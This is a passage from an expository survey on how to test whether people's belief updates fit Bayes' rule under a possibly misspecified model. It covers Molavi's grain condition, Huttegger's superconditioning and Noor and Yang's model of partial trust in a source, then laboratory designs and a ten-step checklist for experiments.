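The loosest test accepts these judges, but an analyst can still calculate a minimum for how wrong their expectations were. Let a and b be the probabilities they gave to the messages that lead to beliefs of 0.8 and 1. The probability they gave to the defendant being guilty and one of these messages arriving is 0.8a + b. This can't exceed their prior probability of guilt, so 0.8a + b ≤ 0.5. Since b is positive, a + b is less than 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Under any model that fits their beliefs, the judges therefore gave more than 37.5 percent probability to messages that never arrive.

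With two states and every posterior above the prior, the same reasoning shows that the judges must have given a probability of at least 1 − (prior / lowest posterior) to something that never happens. If everyone moves from 0.5 to 0.51, this minimum is about 2 percent. If everyone moves from 0.1 to 0.9, it is about 89 percent. Both groups' beliefs fit some subjective model, but the second group's model must be far more mistaken.

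The beliefs of the judge with the three-state prior and the unfavourable bet also fit a subjective model. If her two posteriors occur equally often, then in the construction she expects a third message with probability 1/6, after which innocence and murder would be equally likely. The bet would then be worth −1 to her. She was therefore not certain that its value would rise, and the bookmaker could be sure of a profit only because he knew that this message would never come.

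### How little the loosest test rules out

Molavi gives the analyst unrealistically good data. The analyst sees the judges' beliefs directly instead of inferring them from verdicts, and the sample is so large that sampling error disappears. The judges are identical before they see the evidence, receive independent messages from the same source and react to a given message in the same way. The analyst also knows how often each message truly occurs. These assumptions make it easier to reject Bayes' rule. If the judges could react differently to the same message, one judge's response would not show how another would have responded, and the analyst would have even less to test.

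Knowing the true prior does not help either. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, so the judges are right to start at 0.5. They could still end up at 0.8 or 1, because they can misunderstand the signal even when their prior is correct. The true signal might even be pure noise, with a quarter of judges receiving one message and three quarters the other, whether or not the defendant is guilty. In an earlier section, an observer who knew the true prior could always detect that a receiver's prior was wrong, as long as she never ruled out a state, but only because he assumed that she understood the signal.

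Shmaya and Yariv make a similar point about laboratory data. An experimenter who tests how people update is also testing how they think the experiment works. If subjects may hold any view of it, "anything goes", including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or excessive reluctance to change one's mind. Their convex hull condition becomes useful when the protocol limits what subjects can reasonably expect, for instance by generating the information in front of them.

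The judges' beliefs still fail the test if their prior gave a state zero probability and some of them later give it positive probability. No model in which their messages had positive probability can explain this. The test doesn't cover Galperti's receiver, who adopts a new prior after seeing evidence she thought impossible, because it requires the receiver to have given positive probability to every message that arrives.

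### The grain condition

In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi expresses the bound as a mixture. The prior contains a "grain" of the average posterior if

q = g m + (1 − g) m′

for some weight g above zero and some other distribution m′. This is the same as the bound, with g = 1/c. The distribution m′ is the belief that the judges would reach after the message that never arrives. For the judges who end up at 0.8 or 1, the grain can be as large as 1/1.9 = 0.526, and m′ is certainty of innocence. If the judges forecast the messages correctly, there is no room for a message that never arrives, so g is 1 and the condition reduces to Bayes plausibility.

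When the number of states is finite, a prior that gives every state positive probability always contains a grain of the average posterior. On a compact state space, such as a closed interval, Molavi says there is essentially no restriction. The exceptions involve events with zero prior probability. Suppose a judge has a uniform prior over a driver's share of the blame for an accident. She can become certain that the share lies between 0.3699 and 0.3701, but she cannot become certain in a quarter of cases that it is exactly 0.37, because her prior gives that value probability zero.

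#### Unbounded states

On an unbounded state space, the grain condition is too strict because some ordinary Bayesians fail it. Suppose an investor's prior over a company's value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but companies' true values are normal with mean 1 and variance 1. A report gives the true value plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance 1, and she knows how the report is generated. After a report of s, her posterior is normal with mean s/2 and variance 1/2. Reports average 1, so her average posterior is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1.

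The ratio of the average posterior to the prior at value ω is

m(ω)/q(ω) = exp(ω/2 − 1/8),

which has no upper limit. The average posterior is 11 times as dense as the prior at a value of 5, 131 times as dense at 10 and about 19,000 times as dense at 20. No constant c is large enough, and the prior contains no grain of the average posterior. Yet the investor understands the reports perfectly and applies Bayes' rule, and her only mistake is a prior mean that is too low by 1. The bound rejects her because it assumes that no message arrives more than a fixed number of times as often as she expects. Reports of 10 arrive about 116 times as often as she expects, and the ratio keeps growing for higher reports.

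Molavi therefore treats the grain condition as sufficient but not necessary, and shows that a partition-based variant is both necessary and sufficient. Under one such condition, the analyst can sort the posteriors into a finite or infinite list of groups, and the prior must contain a grain of each group's average. The size of the grain can differ between groups.

To see that the condition is sufficient, let c_n be the constant for group n. The analyst can suppose that the investor gave each group a positive probability a_n, with the products a_n c_n adding up to at most one, and that she was right about relative frequencies within each group. The posteriors after the messages that arrive, weighted by the probabilities she gave those messages, then add up to no more than the prior on any set of states. A message that never arrives accounts for the remainder. The condition is also necessary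 if the investor gave positive probability to every set of messages that occurs with positive probability. The analyst can group the messages that occur at most twice as often as she expected, then those that occur between two and four times as often, and so on. Within each group, the ratio of actual to expected frequency has an upper limit, so the earlier argument applies.

The investor passes this version. Her posterior after a report of s is never more than √2 × exp(s²/4) times as dense as her prior. This limit is about 1.4 for a report of 0 and 77 for a report of 4. If the analyst groups the reports into intervals of length one, each interval has its own limit, but no single limit covers them all.

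The revised condition can still fail, because it excludes posteriors with heavier tails than the prior. Suppose the state is the number of faults in a building, and an inspector gives probability 1/2 to one fault, 1/4 to two, 1/8 to three and so on. In a quarter of cases, she ends up giving n faults probability 1/(n(n + 1)), which falls much more slowly as n grows. Both distributions give every number of faults positive probability. But a message to which she gave probability Q can multiply the probability of a state by at most 1/Q. Comparing her two probabilities for 20 faults shows that Q was at most 1 in 2,500, and comparing them for 40 faults shows that it was at most 1 in 670 million. The limit approaches zero as the number of faults grows, so Q can't be positive. Grouping doesn't help, because this posterior makes up a quarter of all cases and has to go in some group.

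### The same condition in philosophy

Philosophers arrived at the bound through a different problem. The standard Bayesian rule applies when a person learns that some proposition is true. But someone who glances at a chair in a dim room may change her mind about its colour without being able to state any proposition she has learned. In 1982, Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell asked when such a change in belief can be represented as learning a proposition in some richer description of the world. Their result, commonly called superconditioning, is that this is possible if and only if there is a constant B such that the posterior is never more than B times the prior (Huttegger 2024, *Superconditioning*).

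This is the grain condition for a single posterior, and it follows from the same reasoning as the earlier limit on how often an extreme belief can occur. For example, if a judge's probability of guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.75, it has grown by a factor of 2.5, so whatever she learned had a prior probability of at most 1/2.5 = 0.4.

Huttegger extends the result to a set of possible posteriors. The whole set can come from learning which of several mutually exclusive propositions is true exactly when the prior is the average of the posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the propositions. Huttegger links this to the reflection principle, the idea that a person's present belief should equal the average of the beliefs she thinks she may hold in the future.

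Huttegger's condition is stricter than Molavi's because Huttegger's list contains every posterior that the learning model allows. Molavi's analyst sees only the posteriors that occur, so the analyst can add one that the judges expected but never reached. Huttegger's results cover finite and countably infinite sets of states and leave the question open for larger sets, while Molavi's theorems hold for general metric spaces.

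A case that Huttegger discusses shows how the tests treat evidence that is clear in some states and unclear in others. Someone approaches who may be an old friend or a stranger. If it is your friend, you recognise them and become certain, but if it is a stranger, you can't tell. Suppose that your belief that it is your friend starts at 0.5 and stays there if it is a stranger, and that each case occurs half the time. Your average posterior is then 0.75, and your belief can rise but never fall. This fails Shmaya and Yariv's condition, because 0.5 is at the edge of the range of posteriors, so a weighted average of them can equal 0.5 only if certainty gets no weight. It passes the loosest test, because you could be a Bayesian who expected three equally likely messages: "definitely a friend", "can't tell" and "definitely a stranger".

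Huttegger doubts that such cases are genuine learning, but does not regard the point as settled. He cites Bernhard Salow's argument that they would let a person deliberately bias an inquiry so that they could receive only the news they wanted.

#### Two people, or one person at two times

Two people's sets of possible posteriors can come from a common prior if and only if some belief is both a weighted average of the first person's posteriors and a weighted average of the second's. If Alice's belief in guilt is always 0.2 or 0.4 and Bob's is always 0.5 or 0.7, no common prior exists. Drawing on work by Dov Samet, Huttegger shows that no common prior exists exactly when there is a bet that Alice always considers unfavourable and Bob always considers favourable. In this example, the bet could be a ticket that costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the defendant is guilty. The test for two jurors in an earlier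 section was stricter because the observer also knew how often each pair of beliefs occurred.

The same mathematics applies to one person at two different times. Timothy Williamson and Sarah Moss have developed a view of rationality on which your current beliefs must follow from an underlying prior updated on your current evidence, but need not follow from yesterday's beliefs. Under this view, a judge could be certain of guilt on Monday and certain of innocence on Tuesday, provided that the underlying prior gave both some probability. No evidence could take a Bayesian from Monday's belief to Tuesday's, but each belief could follow from the underlying prior if, say, she had forgotten Monday's evidence. However, there can be no bet that she would favour on Monday and oppose on Tuesday whatever her evidence on each day.

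#### Beliefs that pass but should not

A change of belief can pass the test and still be unreasonable. Huttegger adapts an example by Kevin Dorst in which a person has two possible posteriors and, whichever one she holds, assigns probability 0.9 to holding the other, so she is badly wrong about her own beliefs. But if her prior was a weighted average of the two posteriors, a richer model exists in which she reached each of them by learning a proposition. The theorem guarantees that such propositions exist mathematically, but not that they describe evidence anyone could have received. Huttegger concludes that the condition is at best necessary for rational learning.

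### Restricting the model

An analyst can make Bayes' rule testable again by asking the judges what they expected. In the 2021 paper, Molavi notes that if he can elicit their beliefs about every event in their model, including the messages, the prior fully determines which posteriors they can reach. Suppose judges who move from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2 say beforehand that they expect to reach 0.8 half the time. Their beliefs then fit Bayes' rule however often they actually reach it. If they say 70 percent, their expected posterior is 0.62 instead of 0.5, so they are not Bayesians. The judges who end up at 0.8 or 1 can be Bayesians only if they would have assigned a probability of more than 37.5 percent to ending up somewhere else.

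Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, summarise two studies that use this kind of data. Bohren and Hauser assume the analyst also observes the agent's forecasts of her own posteriors, and work out when the forecasts and the beliefs are jointly consistent with Bayes' rule under a possibly wrong model. Fudenberg and Lanzani study people who repeatedly forecast the next signal, and characterise when the forecasts are consistent with Bayesian learning about a stable but unknown process.

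Noor and Yang criticise asking only whether some model fits, because this puts few restrictions on the model. They argue that the analyst should also have a plausible story about why the agent holds that model. In their story, an information source tells the agent how the signal works, but she does not entirely believe it. She puts weight t, her trust, on the stated signal and the remaining weight on an alternative signal of her own, then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture.

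Suppose the laboratory describes the forensic test from the first section, positive for 70 percent of the guilty and 10 percent of the innocent, to a judge with a prior of 0.3. Her trust in the description is 0.8, and her alternative is a worthless test that comes back positive half the time whether or not the defendant is guilty. She therefore puts the probability of a positive result at 0.66 for the guilty and 0.18 for the innocent. A positive result raises her belief in guilt to 0.61, compared with 0.75 for a judge who fully trusted the laboratory.

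This story has a testable implication. Suppose the laboratory instead describes a test that is positive for 7 percent of the guilty and 1 percent of the innocent. The ratio is the same as before, so a judge who trusts the laboratory still reaches 0.75 after a positive result. The judge with some doubts reaches only 0.38. A positive result is so unlikely under the laboratory's description that seeing one makes her suspect the description is false, and her trust in it falls from 0.8 to 0.18. Noor and Yang compare this to an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so improbable that the recipient suspects a scam.

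They prove that, with four or more states, this formula follows from the properties of Bayesian updating other than the requirement that only relative likelihoods matter. Several other generalisations of Bayes' rule keep that requirement, as do the updating rules that de Clippel and Zhang's closure method can handle. An analyst who can vary how rare the message is while holding the likelihood ratios fixed can therefore distinguish a Bayesian who doubts the source from an agent who trusts it but follows one of those other rules.

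## Testing for Bayesian updating in experiments

An experimenter designs the signal and explains it to the subjects, so he should be able to test Bayes' rule more strictly than an analyst who sees only the beliefs of a group of judges. But if the subjects doubt his explanation, he faces the "anything goes" problem that Shmaya and Yariv describe.

A typical experiment uses two bags of 100 chips. One has 70 red chips and 30 blue, and the other has 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag, draws a chip out of the subject's sight and tells her its colour. She then estimates the probability that the chip came from the mostly red bag. Her prior is 0.5, so Bayes' rule gives 0.7 after a red chip and 0.3 after a blue one.

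### Explaining away an anomaly

A perfect Bayesian would answer 0.6 after red and 0.4 after blue if she suspected that the experimenter announces the wrong colour one time in four, though she would seem too reluctant to change her mind. A subject who answers 0.9 and 0.1 could be a Bayesian who thinks that the bags are split 90 to 10, though she seems overconfident.

Answers of 0.7 after red and 0.55 after blue look worse, because either colour makes the subject more confident that the bag is mostly red. As in the last section, a message she thought possible but never received can explain them. She might have expected to hear "red" with probability 0.4, to hear "blue" with probability 0.4, and to be told by the experimenter that the bag was the mostly blue one with probability 0.2. Her expected belief is then 0.5.

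This last explanation works only if the subject doesn't know what else the experimenter might have done. The experimenter can rule it out by generating the evidence in front of her. If the subject counts the chips into the bags, picks a bag without looking and draws the chip herself, she knows the chip must be red or blue. The convex hull condition from the last section then applies, and answers of 0.7 and 0.55 fail it because both are above her prior.

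| Belief after red, after blue | She may suppose anything | She draws the chip herself | She also accepts the 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | fits | fits | fits |
| 0.6, 0.4 | fits | fits | fails |
| 0.9, 0.1 | fits | fits | fails |
| 0.7, 0.55 | fits | fails | fails |

Drawing the chip in front of the subject detects non-Bayesian updating only in people whose beliefs move in the same direction whatever they see. The fitted weights from the Agranov and Detkova experiment suggest that some people update this way.

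Most experiments use the strictest standard, shown in the last column. They treat the stated signal as known and compare each answer with the one Bayes' rule gives. Every wrong answer fails this test, but a subject who fails may have applied Bayes' rule correctly to a different signal. The experimenter needs more data to distinguish this error from a failure to apply Bayes' rule.

### Asking subjects what they expect to believe

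Before the draw, the experimenter can ask the subject which beliefs she might end up with and how likely each one is. Bohren and Hauser show that her forecast and her later answers fit a single subjective model if and only if two conditions hold:

- The forecast is "plausible", meaning that the beliefs she expects average to her prior.
- There are "no unexpected beliefs". Any set of beliefs that she thinks possible must occur with positive probability, and any set that occurs must be one she thought possible.

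These conditions imply the convex hull condition and leave only one model, apart from trivial differences between messages that lead to the same belief. The analyst can find this model with the formula that builds a signal from a distribution of posteriors, using the subject's forecast in place of the true frequencies.

For example, suppose a subject answers 0.6 after red and 0.3 after blue. Her expected belief can equal 0.5 only if she expects red two thirds of the time. The formula then implies that she thinks the mostly red bag produces a red chip with probability 0.8 and the mostly blue bag does so with probability 0.53. If she instead says she expects red half the time, her expected belief is 0.45 and no model fits her answers.

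This subject makes two kinds of error. She misinterprets the red message when it arrives, answering 0.6 when she should answer 0.7. Bohren and Hauser call this retrospective bias. She also misforecasts her own beliefs, which they call prospective bias. She expects to reach 0.6 two thirds of the time but reaches it only half the time. A subject who answers 0.6 and 0.4 and expects each half the time has only retrospective bias.

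The two kinds of bias affect different decisions, because people rely on their forecasts when deciding whether to pay for information and on their interpretations when deciding how to use it. Bohren and Hauser study a firm that misjudges how noisy its signals are while searching, and the two biases can offset or amplify each other depending on how wrong the firm is. Bohren and Hauser also cite an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann on learning from one's own past behaviour in a work task. Participants interpreted the evidence without bias but underestimated how much they would learn in the future.

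Subjects can fail the condition on unexpected beliefs by making an ordinary mistake. Suppose a subject forecasts that her belief will move to 0.7 or 0.3, as Bayes' rule requires, but then updates more cautiously, to 0.6 or 0.4. She never holds the beliefs she forecast, so no model fits. The condition is much easier to meet when the evidence is a finely graded score, because a cautious subject's forecast and her actual beliefs may then cover the same range, and one model can account for both.

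### Describing the same evidence as rarer

Another approach is to describe the same evidence as rarer. In the last section, a judge who doubted the laboratory reacted less to a positive result when it was described this way. She violates an axiom that Noor and Yang call homogeneity, which requires a posterior to depend only on the relative likelihoods of a message across states.

The table shows a subject's belief after she sees a red chip. She puts a weight of 0.8 on the bags being as stated and 0.2 on red being equally likely from either bag.

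| Red chips in the two bags | Full trust | Trust of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or 30 in 100 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 7 or 3 in 100 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 7 or 3 in 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The experimenter can work backwards from her answers to her trust. At a prior of 0.5, her odds after a red chip are

(x + a) / (y + b),

where x and y are the stated probabilities of red from the two bags, and a and b are constants that reflect her doubts. The first two rows give a = b = 0.125, and these values predict her belief in the third row. If she answered 0.7 there instead, no constant level of trust would explain all three answers. Her answers after blue chips give two more constants in the same way. If she expects no messages other than red and blue, the constants for red and blue from the same bag add up to (1 − t)/t, where t is her trust. Here that sum is 0.25, so t is 0.8.

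Noor and Yang explain why trust should stay constant across descriptions from the same source. If a subject prefers one bet to another under either of two descriptions, she should still prefer it when chance decides which description applies. Otherwise, a bookmaker could charge her to switch to the other bet, reveal which description applies, let her switch back, and keep the fee. In practice, a subject may reasonably trust a source less when it makes a strange claim, so the experimenter should vary the description only within a range that the subject would find equally credible.

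Noor and Yang report that Saeed (2026) held the prior and the likelihood ratio fixed and found that subjects updated less on average when the message was rarer in both states. This fits a Bayesian who thinks the message is uninformative if the description is false. The model cannot explain the opposite pattern if it appears under every description, because Noor and Yang prove that no alternative theory would make a subject react more strongly to rarer messages throughout.

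Doubt about a test's accuracy also shifts the average posterior. Suppose a test is 80 percent accurate, but a subject thinks there is an even chance that it is uninformative, so she treats it as 65 percent accurate. If her prior is 0.8 and correct, her average posterior is 0.818. If her prior is 0.2 and correct, her average posterior is 0.182. In both cases she becomes more confident on average in what she already believed, even though she uses Bayes' rule and has the same doubts. If she instead thought the test might be perfect, her average posterior would move towards 0.5.

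#### Sequences of messages

The experimenter can also reveal doubts by drawing several chips from the same bag with replacement. After one red chip, the subject with a trust of 0.8 gives the same answer, 0.66, as a subject who is sure that the bags are split 66 to 34. After ten red chips in a row, the subject who is sure of the split puts the odds on the mostly red bag at about 760 to 1, while the doubter puts them at about 110 to 1. The doubter's odds are lower because the mostly blue bag, as described, would so rarely produce ten red chips in a row that if they did come from it, the description is probably false.

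Hu (2026) uses beliefs after sequences of different lengths to work out what complete confidence in the stated signal implies. Noor and Yang report that 95 percent of subjects in Hu's experiment behaved as though they were not completely confident. Even slight doubt puts a subject in this group, so the figure measures how common doubt is, not how strong it is. Still, it makes it risky to assume that subjects have the stated signal in mind.

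### Asking only for forecasts of the next message

An experimenter can test for Bayesian learning without ever asking about the state. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2026), in *Forecasts and Conditionally I.I.D. Models*, consider a subject who gives the probability of each outcome on the first draw, and then the probability of each outcome on the second draw given the first. They ask when her forecasts fit a Bayesian who thinks that every draw comes independently from the same unknown source. With two outcomes and two draws, they do so if and only if two conditions hold:

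- Symmetry: she gives "red, then blue" the same probability as "blue, then red".
- Reinforcement: seeing an outcome never makes her think that it is less likely next time.

Suppose a subject initially gives red a probability of 0.5, then 0.6 after a red chip and 0.4 after a blue one. "Red, then blue" and "blue, then red" both have probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so she passes the symmetry test. If she gave red 0.7 after a red chip, "red, then blue" would have probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and she would fail. With two outcomes, symmetry holds exactly when her forecasts of red on the second draw, weighted by her probabilities for the first draw, average to her initial forecast of red. This is Bayes plausibility applied to messages.

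Reinforcement holds because a variance cannot be negative. If θ is the unknown share of red chips, the probability of drawing two reds in a row is the average of θ². This is at least the square of the average of θ, so red is at least as likely after a red draw as it was initially.

The test detects some common errors more easily than others. A subject who commits the gambler's fallacy thinks that red is less likely after red. If her forecast falls from 0.5 to 0.4, she fails the reinforcement condition. But if she thinks the bag is equally likely to have 90 or 10 red chips in 100, she should forecast 0.82 after a red chip. If the fallacy lowers this to 0.72, she still passes, because her forecast has risen from 0.5. The test can never detect the opposite error, the belief that streaks tend to continue, because learning about the bag also makes a repeat seem more likely.

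With three outcomes, forecasts can satisfy both conditions and still fit no model. In one of Fudenberg and Lanzani's examples, a politician can choose a Left, Centre or Right policy, and a voter initially considers them equally likely. After Left, she gives Left 0.4 and Centre 0.5. After Centre, she gives Centre 0.4 and Left 0.5. If the politician has fixed but unknown probabilities of choosing Left and Centre, the average squared difference between these probabilities must be

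4/30 + 4/30 − 2 × 5/30 = −2/30,

which is impossible because a square cannot be negative. With up to four outcomes, it is enough to check that no calculation of this kind gives a negative result. With five or more, the table of joint probabilities must also be a weighted average of tables that independent draws from fixed sources would produce.

All these tests assume that the subject believes the source is stable. If the experimenter doesn't put each chip back, drawing a red chip from a bag of known composition makes red less likely on the next draw, and a correct forecast will fail the reinforcement condition.

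When a subject receives repeated messages, the experimenter also shouldn't assume that the subject's latest belief summarises all the evidence she has seen. In *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of updating tasks and then asked whether, when new information arrived, they would rather rely on their posterior or revisit the past signals. Sixty-eight percent preferred to revisit the signals, and this preference was stronger when they were less confident in their posterior.

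### An experiment on confidence in the prior

Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, varied how sure subjects were of the prior while keeping the signal the same. For a Bayesian, this uncertainty should not matter. Suppose a subject thinks the probability of success is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, and an 80 percent accurate test comes back positive. She can update each prior separately, which gives 0.63 and 0.80, and average the two, weighting each by how likely its prior made a positive test. Or she can update the average prior of 0.4. Both methods give 0.73.

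The experiment took place at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in April 2024, with 118 subjects. They saw a grid of 100 black and white squares in which each square was a project and white meant success. The computer chose a square at random. Subjects reported the probability that it was white, then updated their report after seeing the result of a test that was 60 or 80 percent accurate, depending on the subject. For every grid with some white squares, they gave an answer for both a positive and a negative result. They earned $3 for a report within 3 percentage points of the correct value.

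Each subject did 11 tasks in which the grid appeared for a quarter of a second, and then 11 in which she could look at it for up to 30 seconds. As intended, subjects were more confident in their priors after the longer look.

| | Quarter of a second | Up to 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall from the Bayesian update | 8.1 points | 11.9 points |
| Weight on the test result (1 under Bayes' rule) | 0.35 | 0.24 |
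| Weight on the prior (1 under Bayes' rule) | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Chan and colleagues calculate the shortfall from each subject's own reported prior, so a misjudged grid doesn't count as an updating error. Subjects updated too little in both conditions, and even less when they were more certain of the prior. In the longer condition, 41 of the 118 subjects never changed their beliefs.

Subjects' distrust of the test could explain the results in either column alone. The estimated weights imply that subjects treated the 80 percent test as about 61 percent accurate after a glimpse of the grid and 58 percent accurate after a long look. Distrust is a weaker explanation for both columns together, because the test did not change. But every subject did the short tasks first, so growing doubt about the test, or fatigue, could account for some of the difference.

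The low weight on the prior is stronger evidence against Bayes' rule. Suppose a subject starts at 0.9 after a quarter-second look and sees a result from the 60 percent test. The estimated weights imply a posterior of 0.87 after a positive result and 0.80 after a negative one. A Bayesian who thinks these are the only two possible results can't have both posteriors below her prior, however inaccurate she thinks the test is. But these are estimates for the average subject, and random mistakes could produce a similar pattern, since a belief of 0.9 has more room to fall than to rise.

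Subjects' confidence that an updated belief was within 3 points of the correct answer exceeded their success rate by 73 percentage points in the longer condition and 51 in the shorter one. An experimenter therefore can't find out whether subjects follow Bayes' rule by asking them.

### Does this freedom make the theory empty?

A critic could say that a theory that is consistent with both excessive caution and overconfidence explains neither. Molavi, whose loosest test rules out little, questions whether anyone can test Bayesian updating with observational data.

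One reply is to restrict which models are allowed, as the two stricter tests in the last section do, and as Noor and Yang do by asking for a plausible story. But someone who rejects the restriction can also reject the result of the test. A restriction is most convincing when the experiment itself makes it true, as when the subject draws the chip herself.

The other reply is to collect data that could refute a convenient explanation. If a subject answers 0.6 and 0.4 because she suspects that the experimenter sometimes announces the wrong colour, she should answer 0.7 and 0.3 when she draws the chip herself. She should also forecast that she will reach 0.6 and 0.4 when he announces the colour, and be willing to pay less for his announcement than for her own draw. If she does none of this, the suspicion does not explain her answers. This reply works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter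 can rerun the task with one feature changed. It is less useful to an analyst with a single record of past beliefs, so Molavi's pessimism about observational data seems justified.

A subject who breaks Bayes' rule may still be reasonable. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) points out that some statisticians and machine learning researchers recommend giving the evidence less than its full weight while keeping the full weight on the prior, which protects against relying too heavily on a wrong model. A behavioural economist would record the same rule as an error. This rule could justify some of the caution Chan and colleagues observed, but not the low weight their subjects gave to the prior.

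### A checklist for designing a test

1. Before collecting data, write down which models of the experiment you will allow subjects to hold. If you choose them afterwards, you can make almost any result pass or fail.
2. Produce the evidence in front of the subject, ideally by her own hand, so that she knows which messages are possible.
3. Ask for her prior instead of assuming that she accepts yours. Include a question with an obvious answer to check that she understands the task. Chan and colleagues used an all-black grid, and 101 of their 118 subjects made no mistakes on the four checks based on it.
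4. Record her belief after every possible message. One belief after one message can almost never contradict Bayes' rule.
5. Include priors far from 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the prior odds are 1, so a subject who neglects the prior looks the same as one who doesn't.
6. Before the evidence arrives, ask which beliefs she expects to reach and how likely each one is.
7. Describe the same likelihood ratio at three or more levels of rarity, and keep the source the same. Two levels are enough to estimate her doubts, and a third tests the estimate.
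8. If there are several messages, make it clear that the source does not change between them, and record the whole sequence.
9. Randomise the order of the treatments, so that fatigue or growing suspicion doesn't look like an effect of the treatment.
10. Compare her average belief with her prior twice, once using the true message frequencies and once using the frequencies she forecast. A gap that appears only at the true frequencies points to a wrong prior or signal model. If a gap remains at her own forecast frequencies, her beliefs are inconsistent with Bayes' rule under any model.
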